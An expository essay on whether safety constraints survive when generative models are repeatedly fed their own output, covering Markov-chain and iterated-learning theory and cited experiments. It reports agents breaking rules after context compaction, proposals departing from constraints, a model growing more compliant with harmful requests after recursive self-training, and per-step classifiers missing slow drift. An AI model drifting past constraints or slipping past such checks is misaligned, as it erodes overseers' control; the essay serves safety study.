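# Do Safety Constraints Survive When a Generative Model Is Repeatedly Fed Its Own Output?

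## What is iterated self-conditioning, and what would it mean for a safety constraint to survive it?

Iterated self-conditioning means applying a generative model repeatedly, each time with its own previous output as input. In the simplest case, a person gives a language model a paragraph and asks it to rewrite the text while keeping the meaning. The model then gets its own rewrite with the same instruction, and so on for fifty rounds, with no human edits along the way. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran loops of this kind on six large language models, starting from twenty human-written texts. They were concerned that a bias too small to matter in one output could add up along the chain, and that tests of a single exchange would miss it. Most benchmarks test single exchanges, and the human ratings that developers use in training are mostly of single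 answers too.

The same worry applies to safety constraints, which are limits on what a system may produce or do. Even without an attacker, a model's output can stay within a limit in every answer a tester checks and still drift past it over a long run, or it can become milder than the starting text.

### The loop and its state

Let x(t) be the text after t rewrites. One round is then

x(t+1) ~ K(· | x(t))

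where K(y|x) is the probability that the model returns text y when its input is text x. K is the transition rule. What passes from one round to the next, in this case the text, is the state, and the loop is the whole process: model, instruction and state together.

Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, define the process this way and keep the model, the wording of the instruction, and the decoding settings fixed. The decoding settings govern how a program picks words from the model's probabilities. Each call starts without any memory of earlier calls, so the next text depends only on the present text, which is the defining property of a Markov chain. If the program alternates between two instructions, K changes from round to round, but the description still works once the state includes which instruction comes next.

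Their smallest example starts from the sentence "We begin with a prologue." The program always took the most probable next word. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed "begin" to "start", changed it back in the next round, and kept alternating. Another, Llama-3.1-8B, alternated between a sentence in which a story "commences" with a prologue and one in which a narrative "begins" with it. The word "We" disappeared in the first rewrite and never returned. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper on successive paraphrasing, documents similar two-step cycles in English and Chinese.

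Drift is a change in some property of the output that accumulates over rounds. An attractor is a state, or a region of similar states, where runs from many different starting points end up.

The state can also take forms other than text, such as images. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) connected two models in a loop. One drew a picture from a description, the other described the picture, and that description became the prompt for the next picture. *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (Vats, Crandall and Goree, 2026) compares image loops with Alvin Lucier's 1969 sound piece *I Am Sitting in a Room*. Lucier played a recording of his own speech into a room, recorded the result, and repeated this until the room's resonances had replaced the words.

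In a conversation between two copies of a model, such as the 20-turn debates that Ko and Geiping (2026) study in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, the state is the transcript so far. Each turn is added to the transcript, so early text remains in the model's input but makes up a shrinking share of it.

An agent is a model that works through a long task using tools such as email or a database. When its history outgrows the amount of text the model can take in, the surrounding software replaces the older part with a short summary. This step is called context compaction, and the state after it is the summary plus the remaining recent messages.

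The state can also be the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, when developers train each new version on the previous version's output. Vats and colleagues separate this case from the others. In one set-up, they trained an image generator once and circulated only its images. In two others, they trained a new generator from scratch each round, using images from the previous round.

An anchor is an input supplied from outside the loop at every step. When a model repeatedly rewrites a paragraph, the unchanged instruction to keep the meaning is an anchor. The original paragraph would also be an anchor if a program supplied it each time.

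### Models, safety training and classifiers

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the result. A setting called temperature determines whether the program favours the most likely tokens or chooses more widely, so the same input may give different outputs. Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps, guided by a written description or another image.

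Developers first train a language model on very large collections of text, which gives it broad knowledge and a wide range of styles, including unpleasant ones. They then train it for safety by showing it examples of acceptable answers, or by rewarding answers that human raters prefer and penalising the rest, until refusals and careful replies become probable where developers want them. This training shifts the probabilities of different answers, so a refusal that is nearly certain for one wording of a request may be less certain after forty pages of conversation.

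A safety classifier is a separate model that scores how likely an input or output is to break a policy. Software then blocks any content that scores above a threshold.

### Where a constraint can sit

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes two of these layers in ChatGPT. Since early 2023, the company has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with support, which puts that constraint in the weights. Classifiers outside the model also check its responses, and the system blocks those that go against the training.

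A third place is the context, the text in front of the model at a given moment. A company might instruct its agent never to email anyone outside the company. The model wasn't trained to follow that particular rule, so the rule affects the agent's behavior only while the agent can read it.

The loop affects each place differently. Weights do not change while a model rewrites text or talks to a copy of itself, but the state can drift to inputs on which the trained tendency is weaker. If the loop includes retraining, the tendency itself can move. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, saw one model's compliance with harmful requests rise from 26% to 94% after repeated training on its own answers, which were initially safe. A rule in the context lasts only if each pass copies it into the next or an anchor restores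 it.

An outside check does not change as the model is fed its own output. It is usually a per-step check, which passes or rejects each output separately, so it may miss a slow change spread over many outputs. It also misjudges some individual outputs. OpenAI reports that when ChatGPT failed to block content it should have blocked, the classifier had usually underestimated the severity.

### Three meanings of "survive"

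Survival can mean that the rule is still present in the state, that behaviour still complies with it, or that the share of unsafe outputs stays low in the long run. A loop can meet one of these criteria while failing another.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested rules like the agent's email rule by letting the software compact the session history and then asking for the forbidden action. With the full history in view, none of seven models broke a rule. After compaction, violations of the email rule rose by 62 percentage points, because many summaries kept the task but left out the rule. However, a model can keep complying with a rule that has vanished from the state. Violations of a rule against disclosing a customer's social security number stayed at zero after compaction, which Chen attributes to safety training, since models tend to refuse such a disclosure whether or not anyone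 has told them to.

A model can also restate a constraint accurately while failing to follow it. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave models a research brief with hard constraints and had a scripted user ask, over six turns, for a more novel or more elaborate proposal. Kruthof also had the models restate the constraints in separate queries between turns. The restatements were 97.3% accurate, but the proposals still departed from the constraints. Under one judge model, the share of runs with an accurate restatement and a non-compliant proposal ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. Most of these proposals stretched the constraints rather than plainly breaking them, and a second judge model gave higher rates throughout, so the exact rates deserve little weight. Human raters confirmed that compliance fell under pressure,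 finding an outright violation in 7.7% of proposals written in one go and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

The long-run share needs a little arithmetic. Suppose that a rewriting loop turns an acceptable text into an unacceptable one with probability a in each round, and repairs an unacceptable one with probability b. Starting from an acceptable text, the chance of holding an unacceptable one after t rounds is

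a/(a+b) × (1 − (1−a−b)^t)

Suppose that in each of two loops, a rewrite has a 1% chance of making an acceptable text unacceptable (a = 0.01). The chance that a rewrite makes an unacceptable text acceptable again is 99% in the first loop (b = 0.99) and 1% in the second (b = 0.01). A test of one rewrite of an acceptable text would score both loops at 99% acceptable. After fifty rounds, 1% of texts are unacceptable in the first loop and 32% in the second. The second loop's share is rising toward 50%, its value in the stationary distribution (the spread over states that one more round leaves unchanged). The single-step test misses the difference between the loops because it measures only a, and they differ only in b.

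### Priors and defaults

Much of the theory behind these loops comes from research on human learning. Under certain assumptions, chains of learners who each learn from the one before drift towards their shared prior, which is what they expect before seeing any data. This result does not by itself show that a language model fed its own output reveals its prior.

Perez and colleagues decline to do so because, they say, language models may not have priors in the sense that people do. A more cautious term is "default distribution", meaning what a model tends to produce when its input constrains it little. A prior covers hypotheses about the world, and the theory derives a learner's conclusions from it, whereas a default distribution covers outputs, and an experimenter can sample it directly by giving the model an open instruction. It also shifts with the instruction, the temperature and the fine-tuning,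 so one model has many defaults. The default distribution and the prior may be related, and in some experiments the default plays the role that the theory assigns to the prior, but this has to be established case by case.

### Two opposed expectations

We might expect repetition to weaken constraints. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported reliability above 95% for its newest models on long conversations chosen for their difficulty, so the weakness can be at least partly fixed. More ordinary constraints weaken too. In *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of 50-turn conversations, adherence fell steadily even when the user had given only one constraint at the start.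 It returned to its first-turn level whenever a new constraint replaced the old ones, which suggests that the age of an instruction matters more than the length of the conversation.

All of this evidence comes from conversations in which a user, real or simulated, keeps adding text, so repetition is only part of the cause. In Kruthof's experiment, control runs in which the user wrote only "Continue" kept closer to the brief than runs under pressure, by about a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 4.

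The other expectation is that repetition pulls outputs towards a default that safety training has already made mild. When Perez and colleagues scored their chains for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, the scores quickly fell to near zero, whatever the starting text. The pull seemed stronger in fine-tuned models than in the same models without fine-tuning, but both ended at about the same low level, so careful selection of the original training data may be part of the reason. Hintze and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their picture loops. Their 700 runs, each 100 steps long, ended in twelve families of images, such as stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors, which they describe as "commercially safe".

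Mild text can still be unsafe, however. A loop that rewrites a medicine leaflet as pleasant, general prose might drop the maximum dose, and its toxicity score would stay at zero. The pull towards a default can help only with constraints that the default already satisfies. A ban on insults is probably one of them, but the rule about outside email is not, because a helpful assistant sends a contract to an outside lawyer by default.

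## Why do chains of learners drift towards what they already expect?

Psychologists studied chains of this kind in people long before language models existed. In *Remembering* (1932), Frederic Bartlett described serial reproduction, in which one person studies a story or a picture and reproduces it from memory, the next person studies that reproduction, and so on. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, describe one of Bartlett's results, in which British participants gradually changed a Native American story to fit their own culture. Bartlett concluded that reproductions come to match the expectations of the people who produce them, but he had no separate measure of those expectations, so the conclusion was hard to check.

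### Chains of people

In 2007 a team of psychologists made that check, using a task on which earlier experiments had already measured people's expectations. They showed students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette a horizontal bar and asked them to set the height of a vertical bar to go with it. During 50 training trials, the computer displayed the correct height after each answer. It gave no feedback during the 50 test trials that followed. Each student's test answers became the "correct" heights for the next student, though nobody told the students this.

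The team ran 32 chains of nine students each. The first student in each chain learned that height rose with width in a straight line, fell in a straight line, followed a U-shaped curve, or had no relation to width, with eight chains for each pattern. People tend to guess a rising line before they have had any feedback, and they need the least training to learn it. By the end, 28 of the 32 chains had settled on a rising line, including 20 of the 24 that had started from something else. Three had settled on a falling line and one had not settled. Nine steps were usually enough to replace what the first student had learned with the pattern students expected in advance. The three chains that settled on a falling line suggest that people also expect that pattern to some degree.

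Moussaïd and colleagues used a similar method to study warnings. In each of 15 chains, the first participant spent 18 minutes reading six press articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, an antibacterial agent. That person then discussed triclosan freely with a second participant, who discussed it with a third, and so on for up to ten people. The researchers listed 61 separate pieces of information from the transcripts, such as heart disease in mice, and followed each one down the chains.

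Most of the information was lost as it passed along the chains. In a chain that Moussaïd and colleagues present as typical, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information. Three reached the end, all distorted, along with two that participants had added. Information about side effects survived no better than personal anecdotes. The chains also became less alike. On average, 53% of the pieces in one chain were missing from another at the first position, and 87% at the tenth. One chain came to focus on Greenpeace protests and another on breast-feeding.

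The message stayed alarming even as its facts were lost. On the researchers' fitted curves, about 24% of the negative statements remained at the tenth position, but only 11% of the positive ones. Participants who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to pass on relatively more of the negative statements, though the correlation was weak (0.25). None of the participants knew the substance beforehand, so the researchers had asked them about chemicals in food and cosmetics instead. The average answer was on the worried side, at 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. So the tone drifted in the direction participants already leaned.

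Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, tested whether reintroducing the original articles partway along a chain would correct the messages. They ran seven chains about nuclear energy and seven about food additives, each with eight people who passed messages from one to the next. At the sixth position each chain split into two branches. In one branch, the sixth participant read both the predecessor's message and the balanced articles from the start of the chain. In the other, the sixth participant read only the message. Participants who saw the articles distorted 20% of statements, compared with 61% for those who did not. But in the nuclear chains their messages were still more negative than those at the start, and not significantly less negative than those in the other branch. With so few chains per topic, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the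 results suggest that an accurate source can restore facts more easily than it removes a slant.

### The convergence theorem

In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved a theorem that would account for this kind of drift. Linguists call it iterated learning when each person in a chain learns a language from the utterances of someone who learned it the same way.

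Each learner in the theorem tries to work out which language h produced the utterances d that it has heard. Its prior, P(h), is the probability it gives each language before hearing anything. The likelihood, P(d|h), is the probability of those utterances if the language is h. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of each language after hearing d:

P(h|d) = P(d|h) P(h) / P(d)

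Here P(d) is the probability of the utterances averaged over all languages, weighted by the prior. The learner then draws a language at random from the posterior, so it has a 70% chance of adopting a language whose posterior probability is 70%. It produces new utterances in that language, and the next learner hears only those.

The transition rule from one learner's language h to the next learner's language h′ adds up all the utterances that might pass between them:

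K(h′|h) = Σ_d P(h′|d) P(d|h)

To find the stationary distribution, imagine a very large number of chains running side by side, and suppose that at some step the languages spoken across them occur in exactly the proportions of the prior. The speakers together then produce each set of utterances d with probability P(d). The share of next learners who adopt h′ is

Σ_d P(h′|d) P(d) = Σ_d P(d|h′) P(h′) = P(h′)

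The first equality is Bayes' rule, with P(d) cancelling out. The second holds because the probabilities of all possible utterances in one language add up to 1. One more step therefore leaves the proportions unchanged, so the prior is a stationary distribution. If learners can also get from any language to any other in some number of steps, without falling into a fixed cycle, every chain approaches the prior regardless of what the first learner heard.

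Griffiths and Kalish point out that statisticians already used this procedure, called Gibbs sampling. A Gibbs sampler draws from the joint distribution of two quantities by redrawing each in turn, given the current value of the other. A chain of learners does this with languages and utterances. Results about Gibbs samplers therefore apply to the chain, including the finding that the distance to the final distribution shrinks geometrically. The utterances also converge to what a learner would say after picking a language from the prior.

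The intuition is simple. The first learner's evidence enters the chain once, while every learner applies the prior again.

Griffiths and Kalish define the prior in this theorem broadly, as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a given language. Memory limits and experience from other areas of life affect it, so it need not be innate or conscious.

### A worked example

The beta-binomial model, a textbook case, shows how fast learners drift towards what they expect. In this example, a chain of people write product labels, and each writer prints a warning on some share θ of them. Each newcomer reads 20 labels by the previous writer, infers θ from them, and writes 20 labels for the next newcomer. All newcomers expect warnings to be rare. Their prior for θ is a Beta(1,9) distribution, which has a mean of 1/(1+9) = 0.1 and carries about as much weight as evidence from ten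 labels.

If k of the 20 labels have a warning, the newcomer's posterior is Beta(1+k, 29−k), with a mean of (1+k)/30. On average k is 20 times the previous writer's θ, so the next writer's expected habit is

(1 + 20θ)/30 = 1/3 × 0.1 + 2/3 × θ

In other words, it is one third prior and two thirds predecessor. If the first writer puts a warning on 90% of labels, the expected habit after t steps is

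0.1 + 0.8 × (2/3)^t

This gives 0.205 after five steps and 0.114 after ten. The factor of 2/3 is 20/(20+10), the number of labels read divided by that number plus the weight of the prior. If each newcomer read 200 labels, the factor would be about 0.95 and the expected habit would still be 0.59 after ten steps. More evidence per step slows the drift but doesn't change where the chain ends up.

In the long run, the writers' habits still vary. They follow the Beta(1,9) distribution, so about 4% of writers print warnings on more than 30% of their labels.

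In this chain, the first writer's habit existed only in the labels, while every newcomer expected warnings to be rare. Under the theorem's assumptions, the influence of the original data fades and the learners' shared expectations remain. Newcomers who expect warnings on a tenth of labels therefore end up printing them on about a tenth, however careful the first writer was. If a loop of model calls met those assumptions, a rule that existed only in the text would fade in the same way. A tendency in the weights would last, but only at the rate set by the prior.

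The assumptions are demanding. All learners must share one prior, know how a hypothesis produces data, sample from the posterior, and learn only from their predecessor's data. The chain must also be able to leave every state it enters. Griffiths and Kalish describe an exception with two languages that differ on every object and speakers who never make mistakes. A single utterance then identifies the language, so each learner copies it perfectly and the first speaker's language lasts forever. A rule that every step of a loop copied without fail would also last forever.

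### Learners who pick the most probable hypothesis

A learner could always adopt the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability instead of sampling one. This gives the learner the best chance of matching its predecessor, but it changes where the chain ends.

Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, calculated this drift for a toy set of 256 languages. Each language assigns each of four meanings to one of four classes, much as verbs fall into classes by their endings. A language is fully regular if all four meanings share a class. The learners had a weak preference for regularity, and their prior gave the four fully regular languages a combined probability of 2.3%. Learners who sample languages in proportion to their probability would therefore speak a fully regular one 2.3% of the time in the long run. Learners who pick the most probable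 language speak a fully regular one 58% of the time if each hears ten examples, and 84% of the time if each hears only three. Fully irregular languages, at 8% under the prior, disappear when these learners hear only three examples.

The exaggeration comes from ambiguous evidence. In an example by Griffiths and Kalish, two languages agree on half of all objects, and each learner hears one utterance about one object. When the utterance fits both languages equally well, a sampling learner with a 60% prior for the first language picks it 60% of the time, while a maximising learner always picks it. If speakers make errors 5% of the time, the sampling chain ends with 60% of learners speaking the first language, and the maximising chain with about 95%. The maximising result depends on which language the prior favours but not on how strongly, as long as the preference is between 50% and 95%.

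The same thing happens with the label writers. If each newcomer adopts the most probable habit, which is k/28, the expected share of labels with warnings falls to 0.167 after five steps and 0.031 after ten. Eventually a writer produces 20 labels with no warnings. The next newcomer then adopts a habit of exactly zero, and no later writer in the chain prints a warning. Writers who sample would have kept warnings on a tenth of labels.

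A chain of maximising learners therefore ends near what the learners favour, but it can turn a slight bias into near-universal behaviour. Anyone who saw only the end of the chain would overestimate how strong the learners' initial bias was. The chain could amplify a slight bias towards caution or one towards leaving warnings out.

### Language models in the learner's place

Researchers have since put language models into such chains to find out what the models expect. An early example is *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022), which studied BERT, an older language model that fills in hidden words using the words on both sides. The researchers hid one randomly chosen word in a sentence, had BERT fill the gap, and repeated this many thousands of times. Some chains got stuck, sometimes keeping the same sentence for 5,000 rounds. For example,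 once "Papua New Guinea" had appeared, BERT was unlikely to change any one of the three words while the other two stayed in place. The researchers solved this by giving each round a one-in-a-thousand chance of restarting from blanks.

The sentences from these chains resembled BERT's training text, with a correlation of 0.75 between the two sets of word-frequency rankings. Yamakoshi and colleagues call the distribution of these sentences BERT's prior, but it is closer to a default distribution because it is over sentences.

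Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, followed the theorem's set-up more closely. They kept GPT-4's weights fixed and had the model learn only from the prompt. In one task, a program gave GPT-4 a man's current age and asked what age he would reach. It then picked a new age at random between 1 and GPT-4's answer, and asked again about a man of that age. GPT-4 therefore supplied the hypotheses, while the program supplied the data. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps at a temperature of 1.

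The researchers estimated that the predicted lifespans settled into a stable spread after two steps. Across several tasks, the most common answers matched those from earlier chains of human participants, although the researchers could compare them only by looking at published graphs. GPT-4 estimated the length of pharaohs' reigns more accurately than people, who tend to overestimate it.

A stable spread of answers is not necessarily a prior, so Zhu and Griffiths also tested whether it could predict other answers. They took the spread from a task about causes and effects, used it as the prior in a Bayesian model, and compared the model's predictions with new judgements by GPT-4. For causes that produce an effect, the correlation was 0.86, against 0.85 for a flat prior, which treats all causal strengths as equally likely. For causes that prevent an effect, it was 0.79 against 0.72, though the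 flat prior's average error was slightly smaller. These results modestly support treating the spread as a prior. The method also assumes, as Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge, that the language model answers as if it were sampling from a posterior.

*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) disputes that assumption. Its main example is a coin task from the earlier experiments. GPT-4 received the results of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in another 100. The program then simulated ten flips of a coin with the predicted rate of heads and gave GPT-4 the new results. Over 12 steps, the chains drifted towards coins that almost always land on heads or almost always on tails. If the chains revealed GPT-4's prior, GPT-4 would expect most coins to be grossly unfair.

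Cui and Yu show that a learner with no prior would produce the same pattern. Suppose it scales up what it sees, so that seven heads in ten becomes 70 in 100. The expected rate of heads stays the same, but chance moves each chain up and down until ten flips come out all heads or all tails. The learner then predicts only that result, and the chain never changes again. The share of chains that end in all heads equals the rate at which they started. If the label writers worked like this, a start at 0.9 would lead to warnings on every label in 90% of chains and on none in the other 10%, whatever the writers expected beforehand.

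Even at a temperature of 1, the program will return the same answer almost every time if the model puts nearly all of its probability on that answer.

Cui and Yu therefore propose starting the chains from different points, and tried this on six models, most of them from 2024. A Gibbs sampler should end in the same distribution from every start, whereas the end points of a learner that scales up its data should depend on the start. On the coin task, GPT-4o-mini's end points depended on the start almost exactly as the scaling rule predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and Claude 3 Haiku's chains ended in a spread around fair coins regardless of the start. Llama-3.1-70B's end points did not depend on the start either, but leaned towards tails. On the lifespan task, every model ended in a similar distribution from all starts. So whether a model behaves like a sampler depends on the task as well as the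 model, and two tasks are too few to say which behaviour is more common.

If a chain's end point still clearly depends on its start after many steps, the chain is not converging to a prior. But an end point that doesn't depend on the start does not show that the learner is a sampler. The maximising learners of Griffiths and Kalish also reach the same end point from any start, but at 95% instead of 60%. Similarly, GPT-4o's coin chains ended in all heads from every start, because the model avoided predicting zero heads in single answers and so never got stuck at all tails. Cui and Yu attribute this result to the repeated prompting, not to any belief about coins.

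## Where does a repeated model settle, and how fast does it forget its starting point?

Some coin chains of GPT-4 and its successors kept varying around fair coins, while others got stuck at all heads. This matters for safety because a loop that keeps moving will eventually leave an unsafe state, whereas a stuck loop stays in it. Markov chain theory describes where loops can end up and how long they take to get there.

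### A loop with two states

In another rewriting loop, every version of the text is again either safe or unsafe. A safe text now becomes unsafe with probability 0.01 at each step, and an unsafe text becomes safe with probability 0.04.

If 1,000 of these loops run side by side, 800 with a safe text and 200 with an unsafe one, then in the next step about 8 safe texts become unsafe (1% of 800) and about 8 unsafe texts become safe (4% of 200). The proportions don't change, so 80% safe and 20% unsafe is the stationary distribution. For the Bayesian learners, the stationary distribution was the prior.

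A chain is ergodic if it approaches the same stationary distribution from every start. As with the chains of learners, a chain with finitely many states is guaranteed to do this if it can get from any state to any other and the numbers of steps it can take to return to a state are not all multiples of some number greater than one, such as two. The mixing time is the number of steps the chain needs to come within a chosen distance of the stationary distribution from the worst start.

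In this example, the gap between the current share of unsafe texts and 20% shrinks by 5% in each step, since 1 − 0.01 − 0.04 = 0.95. If all texts start unsafe, the share takes 86 steps to come within one percentage point of 20%. The table gives the share of unsafe texts after different numbers of steps, and its last column covers the case where unsafe texts never become safe again.

| Step | Safe start | Unsafe start | Safe start, no return to safety |
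|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| 20 | 12.8% | 48.7% | 18.2% |
| 100 | 19.9% | 20.5% | 63.4% |
| Long run | 20% | 20% | 100% |

As before, a one-step test from a safe start measures only how often safe texts become unsafe. The result is 1% whether or not unsafe texts can become safe again. To measure how often they do, a tester has to start some runs from unsafe texts.

At step 100, 20% of texts are unsafe, but 63% of runs have been unsafe at least once. The chance of staying safe for all 100 steps is 0.99^100, or 37%, even when unsafe texts can recover. The 20% figure is relevant if the loop is polishing a draft that nobody reads until the end, while the 63% figure is relevant if each step sends an email.

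Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, applied the same arithmetic to right and wrong answers. They had models answer questions and then reconsider their latest answer over five rounds. If a right answer stays right with probability c, and a wrong one becomes right with probability r, accuracy after t rounds is

A(t) = U − (c − r)^t × (U − A(0)), where U = r/(1 − c + r)

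The loop above has c = 0.99 and r = 0.04, so U is 80%. Yang and colleagues were able to estimate both probabilities from a single round because the models' first answers included right and wrong ones. The predicted curves closely matched the measured accuracy across eight models and eight datasets. When the researchers changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same. When they added a perfect checker, so that models never abandoned a right answer, accuracy converged to 100%.

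These predictions assume that both probabilities stay constant, and five rounds is a short test of that. In a loop that drifts, a text might be easy to repair just after it becomes unsafe and much harder ten rewrites later. A return rate measured early would then overestimate the later rate.

### Fixed points, cycles, basins and absorbing states

Some loops don't settle into a spread of states. A loop without randomness may reach a fixed point, which is a state it returns unchanged, or a cycle, such as the rewrites that alternated between "begin" and "start". A loop with randomness may have an absorbing state, which it can enter but never leave. The all-heads coin is one example, and a safety check that ends the run at the first failure creates another.

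A loop may also have several basins, which are regions that it rarely or never leaves. If it can never cross between them, each basin has its own stationary distribution, and the starting point or chance early in the run determines which basin the loop ends in. If crossing is possible but very rare, the loop has a single stationary distribution in theory but may stay in one basin throughout any practical run.

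In *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2025) found large differences between models on a word game. They numbered the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26, gave a model a word whose letters add up to 100, and asked for another. In 20,000 attempts each, GPT-5 Nano produced 645 different valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 5. Gemini ended up alternating between "attitude" and "discipline".

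Their main claim is that such loops approximately satisfy a condition called detailed balance. It holds if, in the stationary distribution, the loop moves from state f to state g as often as from g to f:

π(f) × K(g|f) = π(g) × K(f|g)

Here π(f) is the long-run share of state f. In the safe–unsafe loop, the condition is 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.2 × 0.04. If the condition held for language models in general, as Song and colleagues conjecture, a tester could compare two states' long-run shares by measuring only the one-step probabilities between them.

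To test for detailed balance, the researchers looked at 140 sets of three words between which GPT-5 Nano had moved. If detailed balance holds, the model is as likely to go round the three words in one direction as in the other, and the results were consistent with this. However, the comparison requires moves in both directions between every pair of words, so it leaves out one-way moves, which are the most worrying kind if they lead somewhere unsafe.

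Detailed balance also fails in at least one kind of loop. In *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026) studied BERT and four similar models. Their loop, like that of Yamakoshi and colleagues, refills one randomly chosen gap at a time. Under detailed balance, the relative odds of changing two words should be the same whichever word changes first. In all five models, the two orders typically gave odds that differed by a factor of about two. One-step probabilities are therefore an unreliable guide to these models' long-run behavior.

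The same experiments show how long a loop can stay in one basin. Sana and colleagues ran 30 chains on BERT for 10,000 steps each at a temperature of 1, and found 17 traps that lasted between 150 and 4,950 steps. The longest-lasting was a row of 15 full stops. None of the traps was absorbing, because every token kept a nonzero probability. In another example, a sentence about ornamental guacamole in twentieth-century England persisted from about step 2,000 to step 10,000. The sentence was false, but each of its words was likely given the others. Stability in such a loop is not evidence that the content is accurate, and there is no obvious reason it should be evidence of safety.

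Temperature has a strong effect on how long a trap lasts. Sana and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the chance of leaving a basin in one step is at most

V × e^(−Δ/τ)

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, τ is the temperature, and Δ is the smallest margin by which the model's score for a current token beats its score for any token that would lead out. If Δ is 10, the exponential factor is about 1 in 22,000 at a temperature of 1 and about 1 in 485 million at 0.5. The bound is too loose to predict how long the observed traps lasted, but it explains why a loop that moves freely at one setting can be practically frozen at another.

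### What the Markov-chain theorem guarantees

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) proved in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* that any ordinary language model that keeps writing at a temperature above zero has a unique stationary distribution. The state is the text in the context window, the stretch of text the model can take in. A vocabulary of V tokens and a window of K tokens give V^K possible full windows, an enormous but finite number.

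At each step the model adds one token, and once its window of K tokens is full, the oldest token drops out. At any temperature above zero, every token has some chance of coming next, so the model can get from any full window to any other in K steps. The chain of windows is also aperiodic, because a window that contains the same token K times can be followed by itself. A chain with these two properties is ergodic, so its long-run distribution does not depend on the prompt.

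The theorem also limits how far the chain can still be from its stationary distribution. After n tokens, the difference between the probability of any given window and its long-run share is at most

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps, and ⌊n/K⌋ is n/K rounded down. A larger window slows the guaranteed convergence in two ways. The exponent grows only once every K tokens, and ε shrinks because there are more windows to reach.

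Zekri and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny model that has two tokens and a three-token window. It reached its stationary distribution in about 300 steps at a temperature of 1 and about 30 steps at a temperature of 2. At a temperature of 0.2, it had not converged after a million steps.

For a real model, the bound is too weak to be useful. The probabilities of reaching each full window add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1 divided by the number of windows. Zekri and colleagues' count of possible transitions implies that GPT-3 has more than 10^9,600 full windows. That puts ε below 10^−9,600, and the bound stays close to 1 for roughly 10^9,600 tokens. In a chart of convergence for real models, the researchers set ε to one in a million, which is far above this limit. Real loops may settle much faster than the bound requires, but the theorem gives no reason to expect them to settle within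 any run that a computer could finish.

The guarantee can also fail outright. Many programs discard unlikely tokens before choosing the next one. For example, Geng and colleagues kept only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 90%. This makes some transitions impossible, so the loop might have several separate basins or a cycle. Geng and colleagues note that their rewriting loops aren't guaranteed to have a single final region or to avoid a fixed cycle.

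Once the window is full, a rule that appears only at the start of the prompt drops out after at most K more tokens. After that, it affects the output only through text written while it was in the window. An anchor that supplies the rule at each step creates a different chain with its own stationary distribution.

### How far runs of realistic length get

Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each of 450 sentences from books, film scripts and news articles 500 times in succession, at a temperature of 0.7. Even in the last 50 steps, between 66% and 76% of the chains, depending on the source, produced at least one sentence that had not appeared in them before. Only 5% to 11% had narrowed to three sentences or fewer.

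The researchers also estimated a transition rule from the first half of each chain and compared its stationary distribution with the second half. This distribution was a worse predictor of the second half than the assumption that each sentence would stay as common as before. They conclude that the chains had not settled after 500 steps.

A single property of the text can settle long before the text itself does, because a new sentence may only reword the old one. In the loops that Perez and colleagues ran, toxicity fell to near zero within a few rewrites. A safety test therefore needs to track the property in question over many steps, but it doesn't need to wait for the whole chain to mix.

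A chain may also gain a property and later lose it. Sana and colleagues started 50 BERT chains from texts on health, sport, science, food and technology, and had another model score the topic every 200 steps. After 10,000 steps, the average score for the starting topic had fallen from 0.63–0.85 to 0.04–0.20, depending on the topic. A score of 0.11 would mean no preference among the nine topics, so most chains had lost their original topic. At some point, 46 of the 50 chains scored above 0.11 for politics, but by the end only the chains that had started with food averaged above that level. Checking only the final texts would have missed most of these shifts towards politics.

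### How small errors add up

Another approach bounds how far a loop can drift and does not require knowing its stationary distribution. *Editing on the Generative Manifold* (Hu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard bound of this kind to diffusion models that edit the same image repeatedly.

Let e(t) be the distance, after t edits, between the actual image and the image that the same edits would have produced without errors. Suppose each edit adds a new error of at most d and multiplies any existing difference by at most L. Then

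e(t+1) ≤ L × e(t) + d

If both images start out identical, the distance is at most d after one edit, d + Ld after two, and d + Ld + L²d after three. After T edits, the sum is

e(T) ≤ d(1 − L^T)/(1 − L)

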